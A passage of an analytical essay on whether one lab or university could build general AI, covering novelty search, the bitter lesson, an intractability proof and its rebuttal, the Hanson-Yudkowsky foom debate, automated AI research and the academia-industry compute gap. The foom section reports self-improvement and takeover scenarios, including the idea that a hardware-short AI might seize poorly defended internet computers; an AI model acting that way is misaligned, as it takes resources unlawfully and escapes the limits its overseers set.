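The computer scientists Lehman and Stanley argue in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* (2011) that most ambitious objectives do not reveal the steps that lead to them. Those steps often look nothing like the goal, so anyone who picks each step by how close it seems to get will reject the steps that matter. In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, Stanley and Lehman give the example of rock and roll, which grew out of jazz and blues even though the musicians who played them were not trying to invent it.

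The two tested the idea on simulated robots in mazes. A small neural network steers each robot, which can sense nearby walls and the direction of the exit. An evolutionary algorithm breeds the networks: it copies the ones that score well, alters the copies slightly and tries again. In one version, a robot's score depends on how near the exit it finishes. In the other, called novelty search, the exit does not count at all, and a robot scores well for finishing where few others have finished. Its score is the average distance to the *k* nearest finishing points so far,

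ρ(*x*) = (1/*k*) Σ dist(*x*, μᵢ),

where *x* is the robot's own finishing point and the μᵢ are its neighbours. A third version picks which networks to copy at random.

| | Rewarding closeness to the exit | Rewarding novelty | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier maze: runs that solved it | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Easier maze: average robots tried | 56,334 | 18,274 | not given |
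| Harder maze: runs that solved it | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Harder maze without two of its outer walls | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | not tried |

The harder maze has dead ends that finish close to the exit. Robots that entered them scored well and had many descendants. The real route first led away from the exit, so robots that took it scored badly. Aiming at the exit was therefore no better than choosing at random. Novelty search soon explored the dead ends, and robots then had to go elsewhere to do something new.

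This result is striking, but it is easy to take too much from it. The experimenters designed the maze so that closeness to the goal would mislead. They also defined novelty by where a robot finished, which is what matters in a maze, so they built in some knowledge of the goal. In the last row of the table, the robots could wander off into empty space, which gave them endless new places to finish, and novelty search nearly always failed. That is the most worrying result for anyone who would apply the lesson to science, where a great many new directions also lead nowhere useful.

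A laboratory can have AGI as its goal without judging every step by how close it seems to that goal. For example, it can pay people to follow their curiosity. The maze experiments are evidence against funding only the projects that already look most like a thinking machine, but not against founding a laboratory to build AGI.

John McCarthy had the opposite worry, that researchers were not aiming at general intelligence enough. In a lecture abstract, *From Where AI Is Now to Human-Level AI* (McCarthy, 1998), he complained that colleagues had redefined AI to suit applications, and that some of their definitions left people to do parts of the task that a human-level program should do itself. The medical program MYCIN illustrates this, since a doctor had to examine the patient and type in the findings. That division of labour makes sense in a hospital, but a field that defines success that way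 will never work on programs that can examine patients. McCarthy thought that taking such definitions seriously was especially harmful to students.

McCarthy would agree with Stanley and Lehman that quick results are a bad guide to research. But he believed that a researcher could start from human-level intelligence, list the problems that stood in the way and work on those. His own list included nonmonotonic reasoning, which means drawing conclusions that later facts can overturn, such as assuming that a bird can fly and then learning that it is a penguin. It also included approximate concepts, formal treatments of context, and introspection, all within a framework of logic. Today's language models handle cases like the penguin well enough, but they don't rely on McCarthy's logic to do it. He was one of the ablest people in the field and pursued human-level intelligence for half a century,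 yet the people who built these models did not use the steps he chose. His experience is better evidence for Stanley and Lehman's thesis than their maze experiments are.

### Aiming at methods that grow

In 2019, Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta and a pioneer of reinforcement learning, proposed a different target in a short essay called "The Bitter Lesson". He argued that AI researchers had repeatedly made the mistake of building their own understanding of a problem into a program. This was satisfying and helped for a while, but then somebody else outperformed them with a simpler, more general method that made better use of faster computers.

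Sutton gave four main examples. In chess, deep search beat programs that relied on human strategic knowledge. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later, with learning from self-play added to the search. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems with built-in knowledge of words and the vocal tract. In vision, networks that learned their own features displaced methods that looked for edges and other shapes people had specified. He concluded that researchers should work on search and learning, the two methods that seem to keep improving with more computation, and let the machine discover the contents of the mind instead of trying to write them in.

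If he is right, a group that wants general intelligence should look for a method that keeps improving with more computing power, and then supply the power, rather than aim at general intelligence directly. Such a method is a much closer goal, and the group can measure its progress at every step, for example by checking whether the loss keeps falling along a scaling law. His view would also explain why Cyc failed, since its staff spent decades entering knowledge by hand.

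The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in a reply the same month that Sutton had overlooked how much human ingenuity had gone into the winning methods. For example, people designed the winning vision networks to treat an object the same way wherever it appeared in the picture, rather than leaving the networks to learn this. Simulated evolution is another problem for Sutton's lesson. It is as general as a method can be and would presumably keep improving with more computing for a very long time, but Shulman and Bostrom's estimate implies that it would need far more computing than anyone could hope to get. Sutton's lesson can rule out some unpromising methods, but somebody still had to find a learning method efficient enough to work on computers that people could afford.

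### A proof that learning cannot get there

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) claims to prove that building human-like intelligence by learning from data is intractable. A problem is intractable if the time needed to solve it grows faster than any fixed power of its size, which puts large cases out of reach on any computer. If the proof is correct, a lab could not build human-like intelligence on purpose by this method.

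They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution 𝒟, which pairs situations with the things people do in them. The data contain no errors. She may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet, and some program that does the job is guaranteed to exist. A string of *n* bits describes each situation *s*. Out of the set *B* of all possible behaviours, a smaller set *B*ₛ is human-like in that situation. She has to find a program *A*, no longer than a fixed limit, such that

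Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε(*n*).

The fraction on the right is the success rate of random guessing. If ten behaviours out of a thousand are appropriate, guessing succeeds 1% of the time, and Dr Ingenia only has to beat 1% by a small margin ε(*n*). She doesn't have to succeed every time, as long as her chance of success, δ(*n*), is not negligible. Both quantities may shrink as situations get more complex, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/*n*. Van Rooij and colleagues call this task AI-by-Learning.

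The proof works by contradiction, and it uses a second problem that has nothing to do with people:

1. In the second problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, a solver receives examples that pair a string of *n* bits with a single bit, 0 or 1. The solver also receives a promise. Either some short, efficient program predicts the single bit perfectly, or no short program predicts it noticeably better than a coin toss. The solver has to say which.
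2. Shuichi Hirahara, a theoretical computer scientist, had proved in 2022 that this is NP-hard. It is at least as hard as a large family of famous problems for which nobody has found an efficient method, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.
3. Now suppose that Dr Ingenia does have an efficient method for AI-by-Learning. Give it the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, and treat each string as a "situation" and each single bit as a "behaviour".
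4. Run the method many times, test each program it produces on fresh examples, and keep the best one.
5. If a perfect program exists, each run has a fair chance of finding something better than a coin toss, so after enough runs one of them almost certainly will. If δ is 1 in 10,000, for instance, 50,000 runs will all fail less than 1% of the time. If no short program beats a coin toss, none of the runs can find one.
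6. The best program's score therefore gives the answer to Perfect-vs-Chance, and gives it efficiently. That contradicts the second step, so Dr Ingenia's method cannot exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that may look human in casual tests but will go wrong in exponentially many situations. They think the same is true of models of language or reasoning alone, and that AGI is not inevitable.

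Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, located the mistake in the third step. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce 𝒟 as the distribution of human behaviour, but when they feed Perfect-vs-Chance to Dr Ingenia's method, they let 𝒟 be any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. A method that learns human behaviour might fail completely on those artificial examples, in which case there is no contradiction. They proved that no efficient method can learn every such distribution. Computer scientists have known roughly this since the 1980s, and it does not rule out an efficient method that learns human behaviour.

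Guerzhoy also shows that the argument would rule out tasks that are known to be possible. Applied to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, instead of human behaviour, the same steps imply that learning to classify those photographs is impossible, but neural networks learned to do so in 2012. The steps would also imply that learning to tell bright images from dark ones is impossible.

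Human behaviour has a lot of structure that a learner can exploit. Chess players make legal moves, for example. A learning method can also have a bias that suits its data, as Brooks's example from vision shows, and so succeed where a method without that bias would search forever.

Guerzhoy considers whether van Rooij and colleagues could repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out almost any procedure, so their behaviour must include unlearnable parts. But people can hold only a little in their heads, and they use pen and paper for anything long. If the training data include the written working, the procedure becomes easier to learn. If the data leave out something essential, such as the secret key to a code, nobody can predict the result, but that was never an interesting obstacle to AI.

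His objection succeeds, and there is also reason to doubt van Rooij and colleagues' claim that existing systems fail even Dr Ingenia's low standard. If the behaviours are replies a hundred letters long, nearly all possible replies are gibberish, so guessing will almost never produce a sensible one. A chatbot that gave a sensible reply one time in ten would beat guessing by an enormous margin. This makes "decoy" a strange description, though it does not refute the theorem, which concerns what happens as situations become more and more complex.

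Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that AGI is within reach. Nobody has proved that human behaviour is learnable either, and van Rooij and colleagues are right that calling AGI inevitable is unjustified.

### Where the ingredients came from

The history of today's systems is a better test than the mazes or the theorem, because it shows which steps mattered and what the people who took them were trying to achieve.

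| Ingredient | Who made it | Where | Was general intelligence the aim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | Seppo Linnainmaa (1970) and Paul Werbos (1974); David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it widely known (1986) | Universities: Helsinki, Harvard, California at San Diego, Carnegie Mellon | No, though the 1986 group wanted to understand how minds learn |
| Programmable graphics chips | Nvidia and its competitors (1990s and 2000s) | Companies, with some early programming tools from Stanford | No: video games |
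| ImageNet | Fei-Fei Li and colleagues (2009) | Universities: Princeton and Stanford | No: recognising objects |
| AlexNet | Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton (2012) | University of Toronto | No: classifying photographs |
| Attention | Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio (2014) | Universities: Montreal and Jacobs University Bremen | No: translation |
| The Transformer | Ashish Vaswani and seven others (2017) | Google, with a University of Toronto student | No: mainly translation |
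| Scaling laws for language models | Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues (2020), after related work at Baidu | OpenAI, with Johns Hopkins University | Yes, as OpenAI's stated purpose |
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | Paul Christiano and colleagues (2017), after earlier university work | OpenAI and DeepMind | Yes, as both laboratories' purpose, though the project itself was about control |

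Backpropagation makes it practical to train a large network. For a model with ten billion parameters, checking separately how each parameter affects the loss would take ten billion trial runs. Backpropagation starts from the error at the output and works backwards through the layers, using the chain rule of calculus to get all ten billion answers in one pass. Linnainmaa's version appeared in a master's thesis on how rounding errors build up in long calculations.

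Graphics chips suit neural networks by coincidence. Drawing a scene in a game and training a network both require doing the same simple arithmetic on many numbers at once. Krizhevsky trained AlexNet in less than a week on two graphics cards made for gamers. In the 2012 ImageNet contest, the correct label was missing from AlexNet's top five guesses for 15.3% of the pictures, against 26.2% for the runner-up. The result persuaded much of the field to go back to neural networks. It also depended on Li's decision to pay thousands of people over the internet to label millions of photographs for ImageNet, at a time when most researchers were working on better algorithms rather than bigger datasets.

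Attention began as a repair to translation programs, which had to squeeze a whole sentence into one fixed list of numbers before translating it and did badly on long sentences. Bahdanau and his colleagues let the program look back at the original words and decide how much weight to give each. In the Transformer's version, the network computes three lists of numbers for every word: a query, a key and a value. It compares one word's query with every word's key to get a set of scores, and turns these into weights that add up to 1. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for instance, become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The word's new representation is the average of all the values, using those weights. As a formula,

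Attention(*Q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*QKᵀ*/√*d*) *V*,

where *Q*, *K* and *V* hold the queries, keys and values, *d* is the length of each key, and softmax is the step that turns scores into weights. In training, the network can do this for all the words in a passage at once, which is just what graphics chips are good at. Earlier translation networks had to go through the sentence word by word.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback let developers train for behaviour they could recognise but not define. People compare two attempts at a task and pick the better one. A separate network learns to predict their choices, and its predictions serve as the score in reinforcement learning. Christiano and his colleagues taught a simulated robot to do a backflip with about 900 comparisons.

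Academics therefore made or helped make most of the ingredients, and none of the university groups in the table was running a project to build AGI. Their personal motives were more mixed. Hinton had wanted since the 1970s to find out how the brain learns, and he kept working on neural networks when most of his colleagues thought they were a dead end. His ambition was closer to McCarthy's than the "no" in the table suggests. But he published solutions to smaller problems, which other people could use without sharing his hopes.

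### The assembly and the bet on scale

OpenAI, which did have AGI as its goal, combined the pieces, but it did not know in advance which ones it would need. In its first few years it trained a team of programs to beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 and taught a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube, and neither became the main route to its later products. In 2017 a small group there trained a network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews. One unit in the network learned to track whether a review was favourable, although nobody had trained it to do that. The next year the company built GPT, the first model in the series behind ChatGPT, by training a Transformer to predict the next word in thousands of books and then adapting it to other language tasks.

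The discovery in the product reviews is what Stanley and Lehman would predict, since it came from an odd result that somebody found interesting. But it happened in a laboratory with a very ambitious goal, whose managers then put far more resources into it. GPT-3, released in 2020, had much the same design as GPT-2, released in 2019, but more than a hundred times as many parameters. Given a few examples in its instructions, it could translate or answer questions without further training. OpenAI wanted generality, so it had bet that a larger model would be more general.

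So OpenAI deliberately assembled the ingredients and bet on scale, but most of the ingredients had not been developed with general intelligence as the aim. Even the bet was deliberate only in that OpenAI chose a goal and a direction. Its researchers could predict the loss of a larger model, but they could not list beforehand what the model would be able to do.

It is harder to say whether the goal made a difference. Google had invented the Transformer, had more computing power than OpenAI and was already using a language model, BERT, to improve its search engine. It would probably have built very large models eventually for commercial reasons. OpenAI's stated aim of building AGI may only have brought the date forward, by making the company willing to spend heavily on a model with no obvious customer.

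The history also has the same weakness as the argument from evolution. Anyone who looks back from a success will find a chain of fortunate discoveries. The table leaves out the thousands of curiosity-driven projects that led nowhere, so it can't show that undirected research is an efficient way to find ingredients. The failure of Cyc and OpenCog also doesn't show that aiming at AGI is always futile. Their builders had much the same goal as OpenAI's, but they started before the Transformer existed and before anyone had shown what large networks could do. A direct attempt had far better prospects in 2018 than in 1984, mainly because of research that others had done in between for other reasons.

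A group starting today faces the problem illustrated by the mazes. Falling loss has been a reliable sign of progress for several years, and developers have come a long way by pursuing it. But if Hassabis is right that AGI still needs one or two big breakthroughs, perhaps in memory or continual learning, a group that only makes its models larger could end up in a dead end close to the exit without its measurements showing the problem.

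## Could one group do it, or does it take a whole economy?

Many separate groups developed the ingredients of today's AI systems, and one company put them together. An older question is whether a single group could find what is still missing and pull ahead of everyone else by doing so. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, thought a small team might, while Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thought it would take something more like an industry. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the blog posts they exchanged in 2008 and the transcript of a 2011 live debate.

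Yudkowsky and Hanson use "foom" to mean an AI that improves itself so quickly that it far surpasses everything else. Yudkowsky expected this to take weeks, though he said two years would still be fast enough for his argument. He pictured "a brain in a box in a basement," in which a few programmers combine published research with some deep insights of their own to write a program clever enough to reprogram itself. Hanson put the chance of one hand-coded AI suddenly going from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1%, while Yudkowsky put it at more than 10%.

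### The company that keeps its tools

Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, which makes tools that help it make better tools. It sells almost nothing until its costs are so low that it can enter most industries and dominate them. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools that would make it faster to build more tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. By the early 1970s Engelbart had lost most of his funding, and the team broke up. Hanson doubted that even a glimpse of modern software would have helped the team much. He thought most tools need a few key insights plus "thousands of small insights" from a large community of people who build and use them.

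Yudkowsky thought Engelbart had failed because his team's self-improvement loop was incomplete. Better software helped the team think, but it could not redesign their brains, which did the inventing. An AI that rewrites its own program would improve the inventor as well as the tools.

### Why self-improvement might stall or explode

Yudkowsky illustrated the difference with computer chips. Suppose that human engineers double the speed of computers every eighteen months, and that computers then take over the engineering. Let *s* be the amount of research done so far, in years of work at human speed. The computers are then *e*^(*s*/τ) times as fast as at the start, where τ, about 2.2 years, is the time that human engineers need to multiply the speed by *e*. Each calendar year now contains that many years of research, so

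d*s*/d*t* = *e*^(*s*/τ), which gives *s* = −τ ln(1 − *t*/τ).

The first doubling takes about 13 months, the second six and a half, the third a little over three, and the formula reaches infinity after 2.2 years. Yudkowsky argued that it would be strange if progress kept its old pace once computers did the research, though he did not expect it to become infinite.

He also thought that self-improvement could stall. An optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, can work on its own code. It gets faster once, perhaps by 50%, and then has nothing left to improve. EURISKO, an earlier program by Cyc's founder Douglas Lenat, revised its own rules of thumb and used the revised rules to make a few more revisions before its progress stopped.

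Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to a nuclear reactor, whose behavior depends on *k*, the average number of further fissions that each fission sets off. If a 10% improvement leads to one half as large, and so on, the gains add up to only 20%. If each improvement leads to a larger one, they keep growing until something outside the process stops them. He thought smooth progress between these extremes would require an unlikely coincidence.

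Hanson was unpersuaded, because anyone can choose two quantities that speed each other up, leave out diminishing returns and everything else, and get a model that predicts explosive growth. In real economies, he argued, dozens of factors change together, with several such loops among them, and the result is usually ordinary exponential growth. He counted three exceptions (the arrival of humans, farming and industry), and the gains had spread more widely each time. Humans displaced their nearest relatives, but about half of farming's spread came from neighbours copying the first farmers, and the places where the industrial revolution began needed trading partners. If the pattern held, whoever started the next jump in growth would not keep most of the gains.

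### Ten insights or thousands

In 2011 Yudkowsky guessed that AI needed about ten more insights as important as Judea Pearl's work on causality. His main evidence was the difference between humans and chimpanzees. They separated about five million years ago, which he considered too short a time for evolution to build much new machinery, and their brains have almost the same areas. But chimpanzees contribute nothing to science, so a few changes in the brain's design, which he called its architecture, had apparently made an enormous difference.

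Hanson explained the same facts by culture. Language and free hands let humans pass on what they had learned, but culture brings little benefit until a species has enough of it to keep building on. Culture then grows quickly without any great change in the brain. Hanson thought a mind's power came mostly from its content, the huge stock of facts, routines and strategies it holds. He compared a mind to New York. An architect could lay out a better city in the desert, but few people would move there, because New York's value lies in the millions of people already doing particular things in it.

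Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about how much an AI would need to improve, as well as about the supply of insights. Hanson calculated that twenty insights, each doubling a system's ability, would multiply it by about a million, or six orders of magnitude. He called this nowhere near enough, since he estimated that taking over the world would require growth of more than twenty orders of magnitude. Yudkowsky thought two to six would be enough for a self-improving AI to reach advanced nanotechnology.

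But a group that only wants a useful general machine does not have to outgrow the world economy. It could succeed with rivals only a few months behind. Much of Hanson's case is against one project pulling far ahead of all the others, and that part does not show that one project can't build such a machine. His claim about content does bear on whether it can. He also argued that academia discourages the large team projects that bring a lot of content together, because a small change to a big system is hard to publish.

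Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. The audience favoured Yudkowsky 45 to 40 before the debate and Hanson 33 to 32 after it, with many more people undecided.

### How lumpy is progress?

Hanson later reduced much of the dispute to the "lumpiness" of research. Bergal (2019), who interviewed him, describes this as the extent to which AI advances through a few big improvements rather than many small ones. A team that finds a big improvement may jump far ahead, whereas a small one gives it only a short lead while other teams make their own discoveries.

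The size of a project's lead also depends on how easily rivals can copy its work. In 2008 Hanson listed conditions that keep any one competitor from getting far ahead, including information leaks, shared technical standards and firms' need for inputs from one another. A project that isolates itself to prevent copying may also lose access to other people's small improvements.

In *How deviant recent AI progress lumpiness*, Hanson proposed a way to measure how lumpy a field's progress is. Big advances should attract more citations than small ones, so an unusually lumpy field should have unusually unequal citation counts. He cited a paper in the journal Science which found that most disciplines follow the same curve when each paper's citation count is divided by the average for its discipline and year. A paper with 60 citations, where the average is 20, scores 3. The curve is roughly lognormal,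 with most papers scoring low and a few scoring very high. Hanson expected recent machine learning to fit it like any other field.

That was a prediction, and he gave no figures for machine learning. The measure also has weaknesses, including one he raised himself. If researchers cite papers according to their rank within a field, the best paper of the year will get the same share of citations whether it was revolutionary or a modest improvement. All fields would then look equally lumpy even if they weren't.

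A reader raised a more serious problem, using the first atomic bomb as an example. Many small advances went into it, and none produced an explosion alone, but together they took the yield from nothing to 22 kilotons. AI research could likewise proceed in small steps, with evenly spread citations, and still produce a sudden jump in what a machine can do.

Yudkowsky's example was AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go in 2017 by playing against itself. It surpassed its predecessors without studying any human games, so it did not need the knowledge of Go that people had accumulated over centuries. Hanson replied that one large earthquake should not change anyone's estimate of how often large earthquakes happen, though two in a row would be stronger evidence. That is a reasonable point about how often such advances happen. But AlphaGo Zero was also evidence against Hanson on how much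 human knowledge a system needs, at least for a game with fixed rules.

In *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), Hanson said that very lumpy advances, technologies that improve abilities broadly, and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for a long time are each quite rare. If each had a one-in-ten chance and they were independent, the chance of all three would be one in a thousand. But a commenter pointed out that the first two probably go together, since an AI that could improve itself would also advance quickly. If one guaranteed the other, the chance of all three would be one in a hundred.

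The research group AI Impacts largely sided with Hanson. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it equals. Large jumps are extremely rare, and the group found no convincing argument that AI was more likely than other technologies to make one, though it called the question open.

### One system or many services

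In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, questioned whether general intelligence had to be a single machine. He described an alternative called Comprehensive AI Services. A company that needs to translate a contract, check a bridge design and plan deliveries could use a different specialised system for each task. General capability would come from the whole collection of services, as long as it included services for developing new ones.

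AI research would itself be a set of tasks, such as preparing data, designing networks, training them and testing the results. Developers could automate these one by one, and the output of each would help improve the others. Drexler thought progress could become very fast this way, but this feedback loop would run through an industry, and no single program would have to understand and rewrite itself. A university could then contribute one good service without needing to build an AGI, much as academics contributed attention and backpropagation.

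Many AI services could still end up with the same owner. Hanson (2019), in *How lumpy AI services*, began with Marx and Engels' prediction that a monopolist would dominate each industry and that the monopolists would then merge into a few giant firms. Most industries did not consolidate this way, and Hanson used their history to ask whether AI services would.

Yudkowsky objected to this kind of picture in 2008, comparing a specialised AI with human-like skill to an economy that could manufacture toasters but not dishwashers. A machine that could replace a biologist would need to form hypotheses, plan over long periods and use abstract ideas, and those abilities would also let it learn many other jobs.

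In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that the size of the successful project depends on what kind of system works. A system with many parts that engineers must tune to one another and fill with custom-made knowledge would probably need a large project. If the design is simple and depends on a few basic principles, a small team or even one person might make the last breakthrough after decades of work by others, especially if most of that work has been published.

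Bostrom also separated the people who build a system from the people who control it. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, mostly in construction and plant operation. The scientists who designed the bomb were a small fraction of them, and they did not decide how to use it. So "one group" could mean a few designers who depend on a very large organisation.

### How the predictions turned out

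Neither man was describing today's language models, so scoring their expectations involves some interpretation. The table compares four of those expectations with what has happened since.

| | Yudkowsky expected | Hanson expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Breadth** | Human-like skill in one demanding job would come with the ability to learn others | Broad ability would come from a vast stock of content, and Cyc was a promising start | One design, the Transformer, works for text, images and sound, and a single model does many jobs |
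| **Hardware** | A good enough program might match a person on a desktop computer of 2008, or even of 1996 | Most successes would come when cheaper hardware let old methods run on a larger scale | Developers train the leading models on many thousands of specialised chips |
| **Sharing** | AI projects would differ too much to exchange improvements easily | Designs would converge and improvements would spread | Most leading laboratories use related designs and copy one another's methods |
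| **Insights** | About ten more big ones | Few big ones and a great many small ones | A few ideas spread very widely, with a great many small improvements on top |

Yudkowsky was closer to right about breadth, since a fairly simple learning procedure overtook Cyc's hand-entered knowledge. Hanson was much closer about hardware. Yudkowsky could reply that laboratories use so much computing power only because nobody has found the better program. Nobody can disprove this, but a small team can't base its plans on an undiscovered program.

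Hanson and Yudkowsky could both cite language models as support for their views on content. The models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, which suggests that Hanson was right about the value of accumulated human knowledge. But they absorb it through one general method, as Yudkowsky would expect of a good architecture. The evidence from games is also mixed. AlphaGo Zero needed no human examples, while AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the more complicated video game StarCraft II, began by imitating human players.

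Sharing is also less one-sided than it looks in the table. Engineers can sometimes average the parameters of two models that started from the same base, but they usually cannot do this with models that different laboratories trained separately. Yudkowsky was right about that barrier, but it has mattered less than he thought because researchers can copy a method from a paper or train one model on another's output. This helps small teams such as China's DeepSeek stay close to the leaders.

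The number of insights needed depends on what counts as an insight. GPT-3 had much the same design as GPT-2, which suggests that few were needed. But Altman told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2023 that OpenAI was good at finding many small wins and multiplying them together. Thirty improvements of 5% each make about a 4.3-fold improvement when multiplied, and a laboratory with plenty of engineers can look for all thirty at once.

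In 2008 Yudkowsky said it would count against his view to some degree if programmers with only partial insight pushed an AI fairly smoothly up to average human ability, perhaps on huge amounts of hardware, while the AI remained unable to improve itself. Progress up to the early 2020s looked a lot like this. Hanson also made a bad forecast. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he thought in 2019 that human-level AI was at least a century away, perhaps several. Few people who have used the systems of 2026 would still put it that far off.

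The record favours Hanson over the idea that a small team could build general intelligence. But a handful of companies train the most capable models, using chips, data and published research from everywhere else, whereas Hanson had in mind general ability spread over countless firms that each own a piece. Bostrom's rule also needs correcting. The design did turn out to be simple, but running it at a useful scale was too expensive for a small team.

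### When AI does the research

All this happened while people did nearly all of the research. If AI systems take it over, Yudkowsky's loop could still start. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, under human supervision, up from below 1% in February.

That is a steep rise, but Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and Claude's share of the work doesn't show how much faster the work goes. If Claude finished its 26% instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, the whole would go about 1.35 times as fast. The remaining human work limits the gain until the machine's share becomes very large.

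In an outside test, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. Two cases can't establish a general success rate, but they suggest that engineering is easier to automate than judging what a result is worth, and that judgement is what a small team hoping to find deep insights needs most.

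Also in September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues found that the feedback loops from AI to better AI were "not currently strong enough". In terms of Yudkowsky's reactor, *k* would still be below 1. That could change because *k* depends on how good the models are, and they are still improving.

A stronger loop would not necessarily help a small group. Economists often describe output with a formula that multiplies two inputs, each raised to a power. A simple version for research is

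*R* = √(*L* × *K*),

where *L* is the number of researchers and *K* is the computing power available for experiments. Consider a university with as many good researchers as a company but a hundredth of its computing. Its output is √(1 × 1/100), or a tenth of the company's. Now let copies of an AI model do the researchers' work. Every copy needs computing power to run, so the university can afford only a hundredth as many copies as the company. Its output falls to √(1/100 × 1/100), a hundredth of the company's.

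By the same formula, automation would raise the output of a start-up with as much computing as the company but a hundredth of its staff from a tenth of the company's output to the same level. Automation would therefore revive the case for a small team, as long as it had a great deal of computing, but would hurt universities, whose main advantage is talented people.

The square root is an assumption, and nobody knows the true formula. If researchers can test most ideas on small models, computing power matters less than it does in the formula. If they can't, extra researchers of either kind will spend their time waiting for experiments to finish. Another assumption in the formula is that everyone uses equally good AI researchers, but a laboratory can use its best model internally before selling access to it.

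Yudkowsky thought that an AI short of hardware might take over poorly defended computers on the internet, though he acknowledged that there might be legal ways to get computing power quickly. A group that wants a machine to stay within the limits people set can't rely on theft, so it would have to buy or rent computing power. A university might still find a deep insight first. But a larger laboratory that learned of it could run the same idea with a hundred times the computing power and a hundred times as many artificial researchers looking for the next insight.

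## How much computing power and money does it take, and can a university get them?

The university in the last example had a hundredth of a company's computing power, but most real universities have much less. In 2024 Princeton announced that it would buy 300 Nvidia H100s, then the best graphics processing units (GPUs) for training AI, and in the same week Meta announced that it would buy 350,000. In a Stanford policy brief, *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI*, Klyman, Bao and colleagues (2024) used this comparison to argue that no university in the world could build a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) that matched industry's.

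Some universities have bought many more chips since then. A few could now, in theory, repeat the training of a leading model from 2023, but none could do the same for a leading model from 2025 in a reasonable time, and it would cost far more than a normal research budget could cover.

### How universities fell behind

Academics used to train most of the largest models as well as invent the methods. Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024), in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, studied 650 notable models, which were heavily cited, historically important or the best at some task when they appeared. They counted a model as large if its training compute was in the top quarter for its period. Academic labs trained about 65% of the large models in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. By 2022, teams consisting only of company researchers trained around 81%.

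The gap was widest for large models, the kind that matters most here. Of the 23 models with over a billion parameters that came out in 2022, companies working alone produced 16 and universities working alone produced one. The largest model that an academic team had trained on unlabelled data was ProtT5-XXL, which learned from protein sequences. The team used supercomputers at Oak Ridge, a US national laboratory, but used less than 1% of the compute that went into training industry's largest model.

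The gap between industry and academia was smaller in ordinary research projects. Besiroglu and colleagues also checked the hardware reported in 2,333 papers from the 2021 NeurIPS conference. Teams with industry authors reported hardware about five times as powerful as other teams did. Some industry teams had no better equipment than academics, but around 30% had better equipment than the best-equipped academic team.

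Besiroglu and colleagues say the divide exists because academics lack money, engineers who can run large clusters, and the cheap access to data centres that researchers at Google or Microsoft have. They add that academics often want to work on other things. A small improvement to a well-understood method can be worth a lot to a company that sells a product based on it, but it teaches a scientist little. So the 81% partly reflects what academics chose to work on, and more money wouldn't necessarily have changed all of it.

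The divide has since grown. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) publishes an annual count that uses a list of notable models kept by Epoch AI, a research group. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the list for 2025 has 95 models:

| Who made it | Notable models, 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | 87 | 91.58% |
| Industry and academia together | 5 | 5.26% |
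| Other | 2 | 2.11% |
| Academia | 1 | 1.05% |

Klyman and colleagues reported 15 academic models for 2023 and 51 from industry. Allen and Taufer (2026) point out in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* that the number of academic models for 2024 was zero.

These counts are approximate, because Epoch AI's staff choose the models by hand and keep adding older ones. The United States has 50 notable models for 2025 in the full report but 59 in the web summary, Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026). One more academic model would double academia's share, but it would take dozens to change the overall picture.

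Academics can also take part by working with a company, though this kind of collaboration doesn't seem to be growing. Joint teams made about 20% of the large models in Besiroglu and colleagues' data from 2012 on and 5% of the notable models of 2025, but the two lists use different criteria. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026), a study of AI preprints from 2021 to early 2025, found less collaboration between academics and companies than their share of the papers would predict.

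### What universities own

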